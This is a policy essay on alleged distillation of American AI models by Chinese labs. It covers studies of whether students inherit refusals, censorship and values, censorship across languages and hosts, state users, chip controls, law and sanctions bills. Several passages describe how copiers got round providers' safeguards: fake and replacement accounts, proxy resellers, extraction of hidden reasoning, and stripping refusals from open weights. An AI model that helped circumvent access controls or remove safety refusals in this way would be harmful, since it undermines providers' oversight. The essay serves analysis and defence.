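An experiment with evasive answers suggests that a model trained on another model's answers can learn its refusals. In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026) fine-tuned Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B on answers to politically sensitive questions about China. DeepSeek's R1, which often evades such questions, supplied 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the answers in four versions of the training data, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied any remainder. The larger R1's share, the more the fine-tuned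 model's answers differed from those of other models, and the difference appeared after a single pass through the data.

A student model could presumably learn from Claude to refuse dangerous requests in the same way, unless the lab discarded Claude's refusals. So whether this kind of safeguard transfers depends mostly on which of Claude's outputs the lab selects and what safety training it adds.

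Anthropic's second and more important claim is that, in its own research, a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects. If so, blocking dangerous questions would not be enough to keep a copier from gaining dangerous abilities. But Anthropic published no figures, and a lab that improved its model's reasoning through its own reinforcement learning would presumably see the same effect.

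The Zhipu case most directly links copying to a dangerous ability. According to Anthropic, before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu turned public records of software flaws into practice problems, collected solutions from another American company's best model, and had Claude grade them. GLM-5.3 later achieved the result Irregular reported. But in June, CAISI had already judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at cyber tasks, and nobody has tested a version of GLM-5.3 trained without the American solutions.

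To separate the risks of distillation from those of releasing the weights, a lab could train two copies of one base model, one with Claude's answers and one without, and give both the same safety training. Testers would measure dangerous abilities and refusals, then remove the refusals and measure the abilities again. If the copy trained on Claude's answers was still clearly more dangerous after the refusals were removed, distillation would be adding to the risk, but if the two were equally dangerous, releasing the weights would matter more. Anthropic has apparently done part of this work and could publish it.

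### Censorship in Chinese models

China requires its developers to build socialist values into their models, and the effect is measurable. CAISI's September 2025 tests included 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, according to iHLS, an Israeli security news site. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models.

In November, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking with a larger set of questions. Its answers agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points when the questions were in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Someone who uses the model only in Spanish could easily conclude that it is uncensored.

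Taiwanese researchers also found large differences between languages. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared R1 with OpenAI's o3-mini-high. The researchers turned each of 1,200 news stories into a general question without names, places or dates, so a story about layoffs at one factory might become a question about the social effects of layoffs. They put each question to both models in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and collected 7,200 answers.

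R1 produced much more Chinese state propaganda and anti-American sentiment than o3-mini-high. Its rates were highest in simplified Chinese, the form used on the mainland, lower in traditional Chinese and close to zero in English. Some of the propaganda appeared even in answers about culture and daily life.

The study has weaknesses. GPT-4o graded the answers, with about 80 percent accuracy in a pilot, and only one person checked a sample of its grades. An answer counted as propaganda if it showed even a slight sign on one of five measures, including stock phrases. Most of the researchers work at Taiwan AI Labs, which tracks online influence campaigns, and one is at Taiwan's National Defense University. Even so, overly strict grading would have found propaganda in R1's English answers too.

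Censorship can also affect answers about other countries. *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*, a paper from CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, tested Chinese models with questions about politics and human rights around the world. On sensitive topics, Kimi switched to Chinese official messages in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek in about a quarter, whichever country the question was about.

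### Weights or service?

Some of this censorship may disappear when another company runs the model. Arbabi and Kerschbaum put 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics to eight models, including R1 on DeepSeek's own service and R1 hosted by Amazon. For each question they converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then calculated how far a model's answer was from the other seven:

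deviation = Σₖ dist(*a*, *aₖ*) ÷ 7

Here *a* is the model's answer, *aₖ* is the answer of another model *k*, and the distance between two answers is small when their meanings are similar. The result was averaged over all 100 questions. An AI judge also scored the answers for evasion and slanted framing.

By both measures, R1 on DeepSeek's service differed significantly from the other models, while Amazon's version did not. Neither version differed significantly on sensitive American topics. American companies can do something similar. Meta's own chatbot stood out on questions about Meta, but the downloadable Llama 4 did not.

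One possible explanation is that DeepSeek censors R1 through its service as well as in training. Another is that the two services were running different weights, since DeepSeek gave its May 2025 update the same name. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) reports that this update, R1-0528, was the most strictly controlled model DeepSeek had released up to then. CAISI also found Chinese Communist Party narratives in DeepSeek models it ran itself, so moving a model to American computers does not reliably remove the censorship.

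This censorship probably didn't come from copying, because the American models that DeepSeek allegedly copied repeated far fewer of the party's narratives. But Anthropic said in February that DeepSeek had used Claude to write inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions. If so, an American model helped with the censorship, though DeepSeek chose the questions and could have paid people to write the replies.

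Open weights can help users avoid a developer's filters, because they can run the downloaded model elsewhere and retrain it. Customers of DeepSeek's own service have to accept whatever DeepSeek adds.

### Do students take on their teachers' values?

A model that avoids discussing Tiananmen Square may still give fairly American answers to questions about divorce. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two surveys to ten Chinese and ten American models. The first has 36 statements about moral matters such as loyalty, fairness and authority. The second consists of 19 questions from the World Values Survey on whether acts such as divorce and euthanasia can be justified. Each model took each survey 20 times under each set of conditions.

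The researchers compared the results with answers from about 1,000 people for the first survey and about 5,200 for the second, divided between China and the United States. They first adjusted for any general tendency to give high or low ratings, then calculated how similar each person's pattern of answers was to each model's:

similarity = (*h* · *m*) ÷ (|*h*| |*m*|)

*h* is the person's list of ratings and *m* is the model's. The result is 1 when the two patterns match and about 0 when they are unrelated.

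All twenty models answered both surveys more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey questions, the models' similarity to Americans averaged 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese people, and this gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. Asking in Chinese or telling a model that it was Chinese made little difference.

Distillation is one possible reason, since a model trained on GPT's or Claude's answers might pick up their attitudes. Another is that Chinese and American labs train on much of the same English web text. The alleged campaigns are unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because the ten Chinese models included Baichuan2 and Yi-34B, both from 2023, and the American agencies date the copying only from late 2024. This does not rule out distillation, since some developers were already training on ChatGPT's answers in 2023.

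On the first survey, the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people, so it is a poor test of national differences. The second survey distinguishes the two groups better, but the main comparison excludes five models that refused some of its questions. Haslett and colleagues also left out questions on security and political systems, partly because the survey has no Chinese answers to some of them. The results therefore concern private morality and are weak evidence of whether a model supports democracy.

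Together, these studies suggest that a student model learns its teacher's attitudes on the subjects the copied answers cover, and that a lab can then train it to answer differently on politics. If so, copying Claude would make a Chinese model somewhat more American in outlook, and any threat to democratic debate would come from the lab's later training.

Researchers could test this with models that anyone can download. DeepSeek made one of its smaller models by training Llama-3.3-70B on R1's answers, and the original Llama was among the ten American models in the values study. If the DeepSeek version gave more typically Chinese answers to the surveys, or repeated more party narratives in CAISI's test, the change would have come from training on R1's answers. Most of those answers concerned mathematics, code and other reasoning problems, so finding no change would not rule out an effect from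 training on political answers.

### Documented state use and indirect ties

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank, reviewed how Chinese state bodies use models from four companies that Anthropic accuses of copying American models. In October 2026, it reported documented state use and research involving DeepSeek and Qwen, but only indirect ties for MiniMax and Moonshot. The table adds evidence from Anthropic and Congress.

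| Company | Evidence of state use | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | State use and research, according to SCSP; police and Russian defence users, according to Anthropic | Documented |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | State use and research, according to SCSP | Documented |
| Moonshot | Indirect ties, according to SCSP; one user Anthropic thinks was probably linked to the army | Indirect, plus one company's assessment |
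| MiniMax | Indirect ties, according to SCSP | Indirect |
| Zhipu | An annex on Zhipu and the army's Cyberspace Force in a House report | Congressional allegation |

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published that report jointly on 20 November, with a further, classified annex. The report also warns that Chinese models can behave differently from American ones in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. The differences between languages and between hosts make that warning credible.

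SCSP illustrates how a capability could pass from an American model through a proxy service to a Chinese student model and then to a state system, but it calls this the general mechanism, "not a traced chain for every model". Most of the documented government uses date from 2025 and 2026, after R1 had nearly closed the gap with American models. This suggests that officials adopted the models once they were good enough, regardless of how DeepSeek had trained them. Copying has a clearer role in the military papers that Reuters reviewed in August, because the researchers themselves used American models' output to train defence systems.

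State use may also be less advanced than feared. According to a 2026 report by the Center for a New American Security, which Huxiu carries in Chinese translation, leading Chinese models can already support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but their energy needs and slow responses have kept the army from deploying them widely.

A model's country of origin is a poor guide to how it would advise a government in a crisis. *Hawkish AI?*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen2 tended to recommend escalation, but so did Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and a small Llama model.

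### The users behind the relayed requests

Anthropic's account of requests that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded to Claude gives an unusual view of who uses Chinese models. One Moonshot customer, who Anthropic thinks is probably linked to the Chinese army, uploaded footage of one person from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military buildings, and asked whether the person was behaving abnormally.

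DeepSeek's customers included engineers building a case-management system for a city police force. They had made a tool that uses national identity numbers to compare people's movements with police records. Another customer was working with data from a Russian agency connected to the defence ministry, and that customer's requests exposed working passwords for a government database.

These are the clearest examples of the repression and military use that advocates of "democratic AI" fear. But Anthropic chose a few cases from at least several hundred thousand forwarded requests, so they don't show how common such use is. Outsiders also can't check how it identified the customers. If the account is right, their requests went to an American model. The forwarding may have helped Moonshot and DeepSeek collect training data, but these cases don't show what a model trained on that data could do for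 the police.

Some state-linked users used Claude directly rather than through a Chinese model. Anthropic describes a self-identified defence intelligence writer in China who used it to prepare briefings on foreign weapons for senior party, military or security officials, and a suspected Russian espionage group that used it to run much of its hacking. A ban on training student models would not have stopped either, though better access controls might have.

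Open weights matter less to the Chinese police than to users elsewhere, because Chinese companies can supply the police directly whether or not they publish their weights. A foreign security service gains more, since it can run an open-weight model on its own computers, where the developer cannot see its requests or cut it off. It could also download an American model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, is only 84 days further behind the frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro by the index used earlier.

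Testers could build a mock version of the police tool with invented records and run it on Kimi K3.1 Pro, Ergo and a Chinese model from before the alleged copying. If only Kimi did the job well, they could repeat the test with two versions of one model, one trained on American models' answers and one trained without them, to see whether copying was the reason. If all three did it well, neither ending distillation nor keeping Kimi's weights private would have kept the tool from the police.

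## Export controls, sanctions and law as answers to copying

People who agree that Chinese labs copy American models disagree about what to do. Anthropic wants strict chip controls and penalties for the labs. OpenAI has asked for shared defences. Members of Congress from both parties want a public list of offenders, trade restrictions and sanctions. Some American lawyers and researchers would act mainly against the fake accounts. The Chinese government wants the US government to stop treating distillation as theft, and has offered talks.

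### Do copied answers replace chips?

Anthropic argued in February that copying strengthens the case for export controls, because a lab needs advanced chips to copy on a large scale. Supporters of the House bill on distillation start from nearly the opposite premise, that copying helps China get round the controls. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group linked to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, calls it a "loophole" that lets China distil American models "instead of training its own". Even so, Anthropic and FDD Action both want chip controls as well as action against copying.

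Suppose a Chinese lab has ten units of computing, and Washington can cut that to five. Copying might multiply the value of each unit by, say, four, which is within the range Epoch AI considers plausible. Or it might add a fixed amount, say 30 units, by replacing work the lab would otherwise do itself.

| | Effective computing with 10 units | With 5 units | Loss from the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
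| No copying | 10 | 5 | Half |
| Copying multiplies by four | 40 | 20 | Half |
| Copying adds 30 | 40 | 35 | One-eighth |

If copying multiplies what a lab gets from each unit of computing power by four, it does offset export controls, since a lab with five units and copied answers does better than one with ten units and no copied answers. But each unit withheld then also reduces the lab's results by four times as much, which supports Anthropic's case for the controls. If copying instead adds a fixed amount, however much computing power the lab has, the controls hardly matter.

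Copying can make a lab's chips more productive or reduce the need for them. In reinforcement learning it does more of the former, because another model's answers can't replace the student's own attempts. With small models, copying can replace training work, as DeepSeek's experiments with Qwen showed. Forwarding customers' requests to Claude, as Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly did, also directly replaces chips. Anthropic's conclusion is probably closer to the truth for frontier models, although training on the copied answers takes comparatively little compute.

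### The November rule on rented chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, issued a rule on 16 November. The United States already banned sales of its most advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent them in data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere. BIS (2026) said the rule would stop companies from getting round the ban "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". Tang (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, that Trump left on the day of the announcement for Asia, where he was due to meet Xi Jinping.

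Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out the main changes:

- Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that they know will provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo.
- Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence, until 17 February 2027.
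- Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a licence too, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States.

The rule took effect on 19 November, and BIS is taking comments until 19 January. It does by regulation much of what Lawler's remote-access bill, which the House has passed, would do by statute. A statute would be harder to reverse. Regulations can be repealed easily, as the November rule did with most of the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule, including its export category for model weights.

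The licence requirement for data centres starts at a "total processing performance" of 12 million. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold.

DeepSeek reported using about 2.7 million chip-hours to pretrain V3 on the H800, a version of the H100 made for China. With 760 such chips, the job would take nearly five months. One pass through 70 billion tokens, the rough estimate given earlier for MiniMax's exchanges with Claude, would take about 17 hours. A lab could therefore fine-tune a model on a very large set of copied answers without reaching the threshold. The rule can slow the pretraining before fine-tuning and the reinforcement learning and experiments after it, but it doesn't stop a lab from sending requests to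 Claude through a proxy service.

### What the controls have done so far

The controls already seem to be slowing Chinese labs. Uren says DeepSeek's V4 was significantly delayed because the company tried and failed to train it on Huawei's Ascend chips, then went back to Nvidia's. A Chinese technology blogger said V4 can handle only text because DeepSeek was short of computing power and cash. Uren considers chip controls Washington's most effective tool and criticised the April memorandum on distillation for leaving them out.

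Some chips also get past export controls. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* cites a senior American official who said in February that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, Nvidia's fastest. The administration had also loosened the controls in January, when it began to consider sales of Nvidia's less advanced H200 to Chinese buyers case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. V4's delay is therefore evidence of how partial controls affect Chinese labs, but it can't show how the labs would manage under strict ones.

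Export controls may also have encouraged Chinese labs to publish their weights. A lab without enough chips to serve millions of customers gives up less by letting other companies run its model, and it gains users it could not have served itself. The chip shortage also gave labs a reason to develop efficient designs, such as DeepSeek's method of saving memory. Chinese open models would not necessarily be weaker without the controls, because labs with more chips could also have trained larger models. Even so, the controls could hold back China's best models while helping its open models spread abroad.

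By late November, Chinese developers faced both the new chip rule and stronger defences at American labs. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes these as a clampdown on tactics the developers had long relied on.

### What existing law covers

An American lab's simplest claim against a company that copies its models is breach of contract, but the lab might struggle to collect damages. The customer may have signed up under a false name, and a lab in Hangzhou may own nothing in the United States that a court could seize. Alibaba is more exposed because, as Anthropic pointed out in its June letter to senators, it has a New York stock listing and American operations.

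Other laws carry heavier penalties, but most fit distillation poorly. Sokhansanj (2026) goes through them one by one in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, a commentary published by LawAI.

Copyright hardly applies. A copier never sees the model's software, and American law does not treat an AI system as an author, so copyright protects its answers only where a person contributed enough to them. OpenAI also assigns ownership of the output to its customers, so it would be odd for the company to sue over copying of that output. Congress could create a new right in model outputs, but Sokhansanj objects that this would let AI companies control the use of text they did not write. Patent law hardly applies either, because distillation does not by itself use a patented method, and the companies have not claimed that it does.

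**Trade secrets** are a closer fit, but the owner must have made reasonable efforts to keep the information secret, and anyone with an account can read a model's ordinary answers. In *Compulife v. Newman*, a federal appeals court let a trade-secret claim go ahead against a company that had scraped public insurance quotes in bulk, allegedly rebuilding much of a rival's database. That case also involved a private database and copied software, so Sokhansanj doubts it would help an AI lab.

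A trade-secret claim would be much stronger if Anthropic could prove in court that Moonshot and DeepSeek obtained Claude's complete reasoning, which the company hides from customers. Toner suggested in the Senate that using distillation to recreate a competitor's training data might also count as acquiring a trade secret by improper means.

**Computer-fraud law** fits best, though the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes unauthorised access to computers rather than copying itself. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people allowed to see information do not break this law merely by using that information for a forbidden purpose. A customer who pays for Claude under its own name and then trains a rival model has probably only broken a contract. But if Anthropic bans the customer and it returns with false credentials, the case looks more like *United States v.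 Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had entered other people's details to get protected records from a public website.

This would cover much of what Anthropic alleges, including the use of new accounts to replace banned ones within hours. It would be harder to use against SenseTime, which allegedly bought transcripts from data vendors and so may never have accessed Anthropic's computers. Prosecutors would also struggle to bring anyone in China to trial, so resellers and account brokers in other countries are more realistic targets.

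### The House and Senate bills

Congress has two main bills on copying. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House bill on 15 April with Moolenaar as co-sponsor. Senators Bill Hagerty, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced the Senate bill in August. Each would give the government 180 days to find out who has carried out "model extraction attacks" and who supplies the fake accounts. The government would then publish and update a list of attackers.

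The table compares the Senate bill with the House bill as introduced. The Entity List is the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology.

| | House bill, H.R. 8283 | Senate bill, S. 5252 (BLADE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Who identifies attackers | State Department | Commerce Department |
| Entity List | A committee of agencies votes on labs caught after the first assessment | Commerce must add every lab it identifies |
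| Freezing of assets | The president may order it | The president must order it |
| Waiver | None needed | The president can exempt a lab by certifying that this is in the national interest |
| Progress | Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version in April | Referred to the Banking Committee in August |

The House committee voted 43 to 0 for the bill, according to The Lobby's bill-tracking page, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). To become law, the bill would have to pass both chambers, either alone or as part of the annual defence bill.

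The U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026) uses "shall", which would make sanctions mandatory, although the sponsors' press release, Office of Senator Andy Kim's *Senators Kim and Hagerty Lead Colleagues in Introducing Bill* (2026), says the bill would "authorize" them. Just Security had praised the House version for leaving the choice to the president, who could then offer to hold back sanctions if a lab stopped copying. The Senate bill's waiver keeps some of that bargaining power, but the president would have to justify each exemption to Congress.

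Both bills define an attack broadly. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) covers extracting a closed model's capabilities to improve another model if the copier gets round access controls, uses fraudulent credentials, or breaks terms that forbid training on the output. Breaking the terms is enough even without deception, so a company could widen the definition by rewriting them. A Canadian start-up that openly paid for GPT and trained a rival chatbot on its answers could count as an attacker. If Commerce identified it as one, the Senate bill would require the department to put it on the Entity List.

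Both bills apply only to foreigners, so they would not cover an American start-up that did the same. During the *Musk v. Altman* trial, Musk acknowledged that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent. The sponsors have reason to concentrate on foreign rivals because they are writing a national security law, but leaving out American companies strengthens the Chinese complaint about a double standard.

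The bills would also let officials infer a copier's purpose from the number and timing of requests, the use of coordinated accounts and a focus on particular skills. Anthropic already uses this kind of evidence to make its case. Officials would not have to show that the answers entered a lab's training data or improved its model, but they would have to assess the economic and security consequences of successful attacks. That assessment could be the most useful part of either bill if the unclassified version included figures.

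Outside groups have asked for changes to the House bill. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026), the Center for Data Innovation supports a new law because existing ones are probably too weak against coordinated copying, but it wants to avoid "discouraging legitimate research". IAPS proposes amendments on cooperation between companies and on federal agencies' access to the accused labs' models.

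### Would sanctions change what the labs do?

The government does not need a new law to act. According to Just Security, Commerce can put a company on the Entity List if it has "reasonable cause to believe" that the company threatens national security. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that in June Commerce was preparing to list more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, but the administration held back to avoid a dispute with Beijing. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October Commerce had listed no Chinese developer of open-weight models over distillation. The obstacle has been unwillingness to accept a trade dispute, which only a mandatory law such as the Senate bill would address.

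Zhipu's case shows that placement on the Entity List does not necessarily stop a lab from copying or competing if used alone. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. In June 2026 Zhipu's GLM-5.2 led the world's open-weight models, and in the same month, according to Anthropic, the company was collecting Claude's answers by the million. A listing makes it harder to buy American chips legally, but Zhipu could still rent computing abroad and send requests through resellers. The listing may still have had some effect, since Zhipu might have done even better without it.

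Freezing a lab's assets and banning Americans from dealing with it would be more severe. Alibaba has American investors and operations, so it would have much to lose, while a lab that earns most of its money in China would lose less. The ban could also hurt American companies. Firms such as Cursor and Writer have built products on Chinese weights, and Just Security warns that sanctions on the developers would raise hard legal questions for those firms, even though they downloaded the weights under permissive licences. Cloud companies would have to screen their customers more closely.

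China could also retaliate. It has already restricted exports of critical minerals, and the United States has little capacity to refine heavy rare earths itself. The Just Security article supporting sanctions therefore recommends starting with the Entity List, then sanctioning the individuals and account brokers involved, and freezing the labs' assets only if the copying continues. At each stage, Washington would say what a lab had to do to have the measures lifted. Uren also thinks action against particular companies is more promising than general measures, but doubts that Washington has enough leverage or would risk the wider trade relationship.

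### Shared warnings and the antitrust question

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already exchange some information about copying through the Frontier Model Forum. They have good reason to, because labs that one company shuts out can turn to another, as they reportedly did with Gemini. If Anthropic warned Google about a banned operator's payment method or pattern of requests, Google could recognise the same operator.

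But these companies compete, and antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree to. Toner told senators that, based on private conversations, company lawyers seem to advise limiting the exchanges. Exchanging technical signs of fraud would probably be lawful, but lawyers would have to judge each case. Jointly deciding which customers to refuse would be riskier, since competitors could use such a decision to shut out a rival.

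American regulators have solved a similar problem before. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that antitrust law was not "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". A 2015 act, which Congress had extended only until 30 September 2026, gave such sharing legal protection. Toner, Sokhansanj and the supporter of sanctions in Just Security all want guidance that covers distillation, though they disagree about much else. A bipartisan House bill would also have NIST, the government's standards institute, write guidance on defending against distillation, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026).

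### Identity checks and honest customers

Companies already use phone numbers, bank cards and live face scans to check customers' identities and keep out fake accounts, but Uren describes a grey market that gets around each of these checks. Intermediaries supply foreign phone numbers, forge identity documents and, if these fail, pay people in poor countries to complete the check in person. Identity checks also would not stop a lab from buying transcripts of other customers' conversations.

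Stricter checks would raise resellers' costs, but some resellers charge only 10 to 30 percent of the official price. If the checks doubled those prices, users in China would pay 20 to 60 percent and still save money. Part of the discount comes from free trial credits, so companies could hurt this trade more by ending the trials than by adding another face scan. Uren concludes that the market could adapt to anything short of an outright ban. He writes that the export order that made Anthropic withdraw its two best models in June probably would have prevented the copying of those models, but only because it kept everyone else from using them too.

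Toner warned the Senate that many ways of blocking distillation would also flag legitimate customers. Suppose a company has a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to copiers, and its filter catches 90 percent of those but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. The filter would flag 900 copier accounts and 9,990 legitimate ones, or about eleven legitimate accounts for each copier account. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever copiers are rare. A company could review flagged accounts before closing them, which takes time, or look for groups of coordinated accounts instead of judging each one alone.

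Companies can avoid some of this by changing their products. Zhou reports that in October Anthropic introduced "preserved thinking", which stops users from editing a conversation's history to extract Claude's reasoning. Most customers would never notice, but a programmer with a legitimate reason to edit past messages might.

### Diplomacy up to the Shenzhen summit

American diplomacy on copying began in April, when the State Department complained formally to Beijing. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations "pure slander". After the talks in Chengdu in July, the issue moved to the two presidents, who had wider aims.

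In September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House said they had also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and BIS used the new term when it announced its November rule. A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" was due to meet by November, according to a report by Berkowitz (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

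The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the chip rule took effect. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance, a news aggregator and a less reliable source, reports in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

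These results matter more for safety than for copying. But they are some evidence that the two governments can discuss AI while competing over it, since the summit went ahead even though Washington tightened its chip controls the same week. A future agreement on copying could cover fake accounts and stolen credentials, which Chinese officials would find hardest to defend. American companies could check compliance partly from their own records.

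### Comparing the measures

Each measure depends on a different belief about copying, and some need much stronger evidence than others.

| Measure | What it would stop | Whom it would burden | Evidence it presupposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls on chips and rented computing | Some pretraining, reinforcement learning and experiments; no requests to American models | Chipmakers, and data centres in other countries | That chips limit Chinese labs more than data does |
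| Entity List and sanctions | Legal purchases and dealings with Americans; copying only if the labs fear the penalty | American users of Chinese models, cloud companies, importers of Chinese minerals | Reliable attribution to a lab, and harm serious enough to justify the cost |
| Computer-fraud cases | Return under false credentials after a ban | The people and resellers accused | Records that tie a person to the evasion |
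| New rights in model outputs | Training on outputs, even by honest customers | Academics, start-ups and open-model developers | That copying does more harm than the lost competition |
| Information-sharing | Easy moves from one American provider to another | Few outsiders, if companies share only signs of fraud | That the same operators target several companies |
| Identity checks and filters | Cheap and careless copying | Honest customers, especially abroad | That a company can tell copying from ordinary use |
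| Agreement with Beijing | Campaigns that Chinese authorities are willing to punish | Chinese labs, and whoever pays for American concessions | That both governments can verify compliance |

### The case for narrower measures

In the essay *The Distillation Panic*, Lambert objects to calling a common technique an attack. The word could do harm in the bills, which apply it to any foreigner who breaks certain terms of service. Developers of small and open models, many of them American, rely on other models' answers for training data. They might give up lawful work if they could not tell which uses Congress or a company's lawyers would treat as theft. Both bills exempt authorised training and recognise it as legitimate research, as their supporters can point out, but the company that owns the model decides what to authorise, and it may be a competitor of the developer seeking permission.

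Sokhansanj proposes acting against deception and leaving distillation itself alone. The government would help companies share warnings, identify networks of false accounts and build computer-fraud cases. Before Congress goes further, CAISI would study whether distillation improves dangerous abilities, whether it passes on or removes safeguards, and whether open-weight models already offer the same help. Toner also favours measures that work against several threats at once. She worries that a company told to look for distillation might take staff away from detecting Chinese cyberattacks, and that someone who stole a model's weights would gain far more than someone who distilled it. She wants the FBI and intelligence agencies to find out whether Chinese labs coordinate their campaigns and whether the Chinese government helps them.

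Delaying sanctions for a year would do almost no harm if copying contributes little to Chinese labs' progress. But if copying saves them most of their computing, they could use the year to distil another generation of American models, and later sanctions could not undo what they had gained. Shared warnings and fraud cases are worth pursuing either way, because scammers and hackers also use false accounts. Congress could first pass the two bills' assessment provisions, then vote on mandatory sanctions once it had the results.
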